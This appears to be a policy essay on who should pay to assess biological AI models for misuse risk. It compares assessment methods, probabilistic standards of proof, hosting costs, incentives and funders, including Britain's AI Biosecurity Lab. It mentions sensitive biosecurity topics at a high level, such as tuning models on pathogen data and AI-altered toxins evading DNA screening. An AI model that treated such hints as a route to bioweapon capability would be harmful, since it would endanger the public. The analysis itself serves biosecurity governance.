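NIH paid for the mouse experiments that helped it relax its cloning rules, and thousands of laboratories benefited without spending anything. No equivalent body pays to assess biological AI models. An assessment could take an hour with an online form or months in a laboratory. Published prices are scarce, so the people and equipment a method needs are often the best guide to its cost.

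### From a questionnaire to a laboratory

The cheapest method is a questionnaire that the developer fills in. RAND plans to offer one as part of its Risk Index Observatory. Developers will enter their model's characteristics and release plans, and get back a risk rating with pointers to voluntary safeguards. RAND says this calculator will not be a safety certificate, which seems right because a rating can only reflect what the developer knows. The five-person genome group has run only standard prediction tasks, so it could honestly report no worrying capability. A less honest group could keep changing its answers until the rating fell. A questionnaire is more useful for picking out models that need a closer look. It creates little dangerous knowledge, although a public scoring rule might help a malicious person decide which models to download.

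Literature reviews of the kind Halstead recommends don't depend on the developer's answers, and they would be affordable even without the automated screening that RAND plans. If two specialists each spent two days on every one of the 1,131 tools in the Global Risk Index's original pool, the work would take about 4,500 working days, or roughly 20 years of one person's time, which a government could buy for a few million dollars. Finding the specialists would be harder than paying them. A review can find only abilities that somebody has tested and reported, and its main hazard is that the finished list of worrying models could leak.

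For a computational test, an assessor gives the model questions with known answers, such as how particular mutations changed a virus in laboratory measurements, and scores the results. A more demanding assessor would first train a copy of the model on pathogen data, since a malicious person could do the same. Computing time would cost little for the smallest models, which took about a day to train on one graphics processor. Measurements are scarce, and without them an assessor cannot score the model's predictions.

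Assessors can't save much by testing only large models, because the computing power used to train a model is a weak guide to its danger. RFdiffusion, a University of Washington tool that designs proteins unlike any in nature, took less than 1/600 as many operations to train as AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Rivera thinks designing new proteins could be the more hazardous ability.

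A thorough computational test can produce hazardous tools and data. Microsoft's researchers tested whether AI-altered toxins could get past DNA screening, and the results could help someone evade that screening. Carter and Butchello report that Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, announced tiered access to this material. Anyone who trained a copy of a genome model on pathogen data would have to guard or delete the copy for the same reason.

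Expert review costs more because it needs expertise that machine-learning groups lack. According to Carter and Butchello, a good review draws on knowledge of how weapons programmes develop biological agents and where they get stuck, what other resources an attacker could combine with the model, and what different kinds of attacker can do and want. Rivera doubts that even the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has enough of this expertise, and suggests that it work with the defence, energy and health departments. Reviewers may also write down a plausible route to causing harm, which someone then has to keep secret.

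Expert time gets expensive if nobody decides which outcomes matter most. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* calls the many complex biosecurity evaluations that leading AI companies run costly. It recommends that CAISI rank the outcomes it most wants to prevent, then identify the capabilities that would lead to them, before designing tests. One of the few published prices comes from OpenAI, which has a $50,000 bounty programme for vetted outsiders who try to break its biological safeguards, according to the Hindustan Times. These outsiders test the safeguards on OpenAI's own models, which is a narrower job than assessing what a genome model can do.

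Only laboratory work can confirm whether a model's designs function, as the phage study did for the Evo models. Such work takes months. Halstead considers it too dangerous and too costly for a virus that infects people, and the American policy of July 2026 would probably rule out federal money for it. An assessor could instead use a harmless substitute, such as phages for a genome model, or gene-therapy viruses for a model that alters viral surfaces. This would measure the model's general skill, but the assessor would have to guess how much of it carried over to human pathogens.

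### Why "shown safe" is harder to reach

One working example is enough to show that a model is dangerous, but showing that it is safe would require ruling out every harmful use, including use with other tools or after further training on data that don't exist yet. If an assessor gets nothing harmful out of a model in a hundred attempts, the model may be harmless, or the assessor may lack the skill of a determined attacker.

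Showing danger is also difficult in practice, because a computer prediction that a design would be dangerous may be wrong, and nobody should run the experiment that would settle it. A regulator who insisted on a working example would therefore have to wait for an attack.

The standard of proof therefore has to be a matter of probability. In the invented example, in which restricting a harmless model loses $1 million and opening a high-risk one loses $99 million, a regulator making a final decision should restrict a model that has more than a 1% chance of being high-risk. Suppose that a model starts at 2%, and that a test catches 80% of high-risk models and never flags a harmless one. If the model passes, the chance that it is high-risk falls to

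(0.02 × 0.2) / (0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98) ≈ 0.4%

and the regulator should release it. If the test catches only 40% of high-risk models, a pass leaves the chance at about 1.2%, and the model should stay restricted. The test has to catch slightly more than half of them for a pass to justify release.

For a model trained on pathogen data, which had a 13% chance of being high-risk in the earlier example, the test would have to catch about 93% of high-risk models. Regulators should therefore ask for more evidence when a model has more warning signs. A modest test could be enough for the genome group if its data contained no human viruses, but the influenza group would need a much more thorough one.

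Neither the civil nor the criminal standard of proof would work here. Nearly every model is more likely than not to be harmless, so the civil standard would release almost all of them, including the one with a 13% chance of being high-risk. Almost no model could meet the criminal standard, which would require proof beyond reasonable doubt that it is safe.

The weak point in this approach is the 80%, because measuring how many dangerous models a test catches requires models known to be dangerous, and there are hardly any. An assessor could instead train a copy of a public model on hazardous data in a secure facility, then check that the test flags the copy but not the original. Researchers have already made a suitable pair by training Evo 2 on 110 human viruses. A test that couldn't tell those two apart would be useless for screening, and even one that could might miss a model that was dangerous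 in some other way.

A regulator could turn this into a rule by publishing a list of capabilities and an accepted test for each. A developer whose model passed could release it, and the regulator could not ask for more unless new evidence appeared or the developer changed the model. Some dangerous models would get through. But developers would know when they had finished, which they cannot know if the law only requires them to show that a model is safe.

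### Hosting is a separate bill

An assessment is mostly a one-time expense until somebody changes the model. Hosting a model under controls is an expense for as long as anyone uses it, whether or not anyone ever assesses it.

Rivera calls cost the most significant barrier to managed access. He argues that servers able to handle outside users would be too expensive for most academic groups, and that the groups would probably get no extra money or staff to build and maintain the interface. He gives no figure. If a suitable graphics processor rents for $2 an hour and half of a software engineer's time costs $75,000 a year, running the processor all year would cost about $17,500, and the engineer would account for four-fifths of the total. On these guesses, a small model's developers could probably find the money for a server but not for an engineer to maintain it. Large models with many users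 would need far more hardware. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* also raises concerns about long-term maintenance, which has to continue after the grant runs out.

A group can avoid most of this expense if the rule allows downloads. Hugging Face, the public hosting site, lets developers require users to register and accept a licence before downloading a model. Adding an affiliation check would bring this close to level 2 of the NTI scheme. Rivera's objection is much stronger against a rule that starts unassessed models at level 3, where developers have to confirm users' identities and look for evidence of scientific work. The licence is also stricter at that level. Carter and Butchello would forbid users of level 3 and 4 models to share them further, and suggest a signed agreement instead of a tick box.

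Carter and Butchello interviewed people at six organisations that had set up managed access or were considering it. The two smallest complained about money.

- A small international organisation had software and data from a study of DNA screening. It expected to spend staff time on every applicant, and legal fees on data agreements and export controls.
- A small foundation that shares biological datasets had spent significant time and legal fees on its licences, and had continuing hosting bills. It controlled access mainly so that the scientists who supplied data could publish first. Checking users cost it little because it already knew nearly all of them.

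Of the two American national laboratories, the one that develops tools for biodefence reported no trouble with staff, computing, licences or checks on users. The other, the group whose government sponsor had told it to keep its epidemic model closed, also had the resources it needed, but the full model took so much computing that its use was limited. Staff there said the sponsor's instruction had made the decision much easier.

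The remaining two organisations had money but lacked guidance. An international vaccine collaboration had to deal with export controls, human genetic data and partners in many countries. A funder that also develops models had evaluated its models in detail with biosecurity experts, but had not decided who should get access to what.

None of the six was an ordinary university laboratory, though such laboratories build most of these models, and Carter and Butchello don't report how much money was involved. Their cases are consistent with Rivera's claim but don't test it.

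A shared platform would spread the fixed costs. Carter and Butchello want research funders to provide free or cheap computing to developers who follow managed access procedures. Interviewees warned that a platform would be expensive to maintain and that people might not trust it. Some foreign users could have trouble joining one run by the American government, such as the national laboratory facilities that Rivera proposes. One interviewee said that scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

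### Defaults that make people disclose what they know

The choice of a starting position can prompt people to disclose information. In contract law, courts apply default rules to whatever a contract leaves out. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that a court should sometimes choose a rule that one party dislikes, because that party will then speak up to change it. They called such rules penalty defaults. The usual advice had been to choose the rule that most parties would have wanted.

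One example is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A mill stood idle because a carrier was late in delivering its broken crankshaft, which the makers needed as a pattern for a new one. The court refused the owners their lost profits because the carrier had no reason to expect such a loss. This rule gives a mill owner with a lot at stake a reason to tell the carrier in advance, and the carrier can then take more care and charge for it. If carriers were liable for every loss, the owner would have no reason to mention the stakes.

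A restrictive start works in a similar way for biological models, where the developer is the better-informed party. A developer who wants to release a restricted model has to hand over the records, but gains nothing by doing so if the model starts out unrestricted.

The two rules also differ when a developer keeps quiet about a dangerous capability. If the genome group discovers that its model is unexpectedly good at something dangerous and tells nobody, the model stays behind controls under a restrictive start but stays open under a permissive one.

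Some lawyers dispute this argument. In *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* (2006), Eric Posner doubted that courts really use such rules and argued that the standard examples have other explanations. For biological models, the larger problem is that a default can only make people disclose information they already have. The genome group can hand over its list of sequences, but it has never tested for misuse, so it has no results to disclose and would need money to produce them.

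When assessments are expensive, a missing one is also hard to interpret. The restricted tier would include many harmless models whose developers could not afford to have them assessed. If every developer knew how risky its model was and could prove it for free, the developers of harmless models would all come forward, and the regulator could be suspicious of the rest.

A regulator can get much of the benefit cheaply by first asking developers only for what they already have: the training data list, the test results, the intended users and any previous assessment of the original model. It could then keep expensive tests for models whose records raise a concern.

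### What a developer would pay

In the invented example, if nobody is going to assess a model with a 2% chance of being high-risk, a regulator should restrict it, and the expected cost of doing so is $980,000. A perfect assessment would remove that cost, so it is worth up to $980,000 to society.

An assessment is worth much less to the developer than to society, because most of the benefit of a free scientific model goes to the people who use it. Suppose the developer gets a tenth of the $1 million benefit, through citations, grants and reputation. An assessment has a 98% chance of leading to the model's release, so the developer would pay at most $98,000 for it. If the assessment cost $300,000, it would be well worth the price to society, but the developer would not buy it and the model would stay restricted.

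Under a permissive start, the developer already has its $100,000 and would pay up to $2,000 to avoid an assessment, because there is a 2% chance that the result would take that money away. Society would gain more from an assessment than it would under a restrictive start, because leaving the model open has an expected cost of $1.98 million. This gain assumes that the assessor finishes before anyone downloads the weights.

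| Chance that the model is high-risk | Most that a perfect assessment is worth to society | Most the developer would pay if the model starts restricted | Most the developer would pay if it starts open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | $19,800 | $99,980 | Nothing |
| 0.5% | $495,000 | $99,500 | Nothing |
| 2% | $980,000 | $98,000 | Nothing |
| 13% | $870,000 | $87,000 | Nothing |

The second column compares the assessment with the better of two choices made without one, permanently opening the model or permanently restricting it. The developer's figure barely changes from row to row, because the developer is paying to get its model released and doesn't count the danger to other people. If a government restricts models that are almost certainly harmless, developers will be willing to spend up to about $100,000 on assessments worth less than $20,000 to society. For the riskier models, where assessments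 are worth most, developers will spend too little. A conditional start avoids some of the waste by letting models without warning signs skip the assessment.

These are upper limits. A university group may have no budget that covers the work. The FDA's standard fee for reviewing a new kind of medical device is $191,020, which is nearly twice what the developer in the example would pay and doesn't include the applicant's own studies.

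### Five possible payers

Since most of the benefit of an assessment goes to people other than the developer, someone else should probably pay most of the cost. The possible funders differ in how much they care that the assessment is careful and how free they are to report a bad result.

| Payer | Reason to want a careful assessment | Effect on small laboratories | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
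| Developer | Little, since it wants a quick pass | Hardest on the poorest groups | Weak if the developer chooses the assessor |
| Research funder | Avoids blame for a dangerous project, but wants its projects to publish | Light if the grant covers the cost | Moderate |
| Hosting platform | Protects its reputation, but wants more models | Light if the platform absorbs the cost | Moderate |
| Government | Answers to the people an attack would hurt | None, apart from time spent waiting | Strong, except for models it paid for |
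| Pooled fees | Depends on who runs the fund | Depends on who pays in | Strong if the fund chooses the assessor |

There is good evidence that inspections can be unreliable when the party under inspection picks and pays the inspector. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the existing system, the auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for one type of air pollution, when 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

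The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the central fund alone. Assessors of biological models may also be more scrupulous than the Gujarat auditors, or care more about their scientific reputation. But pollution is far easier to measure than capabilities that could be misused, and without an agreed test it would be harder to catch an assessor who was too generous.

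Research funders can plan for an assessment before anyone trains the model. A grant could include money for an assessment and, if the model turned out to be high-risk, for several years of hosting. A small university group would then face the same rule as a rich one without paying for the assessment or hosting itself. This would not help companies, or groups that build models without a dedicated grant, which is easy when training takes a day.

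Hosting platforms see nearly every open model when it is released, so they could require a questionnaire with each upload at little cost. They are poorly placed to pay for deeper assessments, because a platform that held up models for months would lose them to a competitor, and developers can always put the files on their own websites.

Governments answer to the people who would be hurt in an attack, and their assessors may have secret information about threats that no university has. But their assessments could be slow, as EPA's backlog of new chemicals shows. A government that pays to assess restricted models also decides how long they stay restricted, so a budget cut would prolong the restrictions, just as a stricter law would.

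Pooled fees would work best if those who benefit from the models pay in. Suppose that assessors examine 50 flagged models a year at $100,000 each, or $5 million in all. If the developers of all 500 or so new models shared the cost equally, each would owe $10,000, a lot for a group whose model took a day to train. Drug and biotechnology companies that use open academic models could pay the $5 million far more easily, though officials would have to define who counts as a user. In Europe, chemical companies that sell the same substance share the cost of testing it, but few biological models have several developers with an equal interest in the result.

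### Britain's new biosecurity lab

In October 2026 the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, which sounds as if it could do this work. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government will provide £100 million and OpenAI and Anthropic up to £200 million more. The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee.

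The government has not yet given the UK's AI biosecurity lab the job of assessing biological AI models. The Cabinet Office lists two initial tasks, detecting new biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. The Hindustan Times adds a second objective, making sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, but the government's announcement says only that the lab's research will strengthen resilience to biological risks, including those that AI creates. The lab could still take on assessments, since Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that further details of its remit have yet to emerge.

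The UK government's contribution is $134 million, according to Reid (2026), *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, a Bloomberg report whose headline gives euros instead of pounds. If it were spent on assessments, it would pay for 50 a year for more than 25 years at the invented price of $100,000 each. The companies' contributions are less useful for this purpose, because they are mostly computing, credits for their models, access and technical support, while an assessor of biological models needs virologists and, for some tests, a secure laboratory.

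The same announcements included an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, the British body that tests leading AI models. Eastern Eye reports that the money will support its testing and research. The institute already has assessors, and Halstead noted around 2024 that it was doing some work on biological tools but had published little about it. It mainly tests general-purpose systems, and the announcement does not commit any of the new money to genome or protein models.

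The new lab would also have a conflict of interest as an assessor. Google DeepMind, which makes AlphaFold, is one of its research partners and may give it access to specialised science models. Basecamp Research, a British company, will supply its own biological models and expertise. The lab could have to assess either partner's models while relying on that partner's tools.
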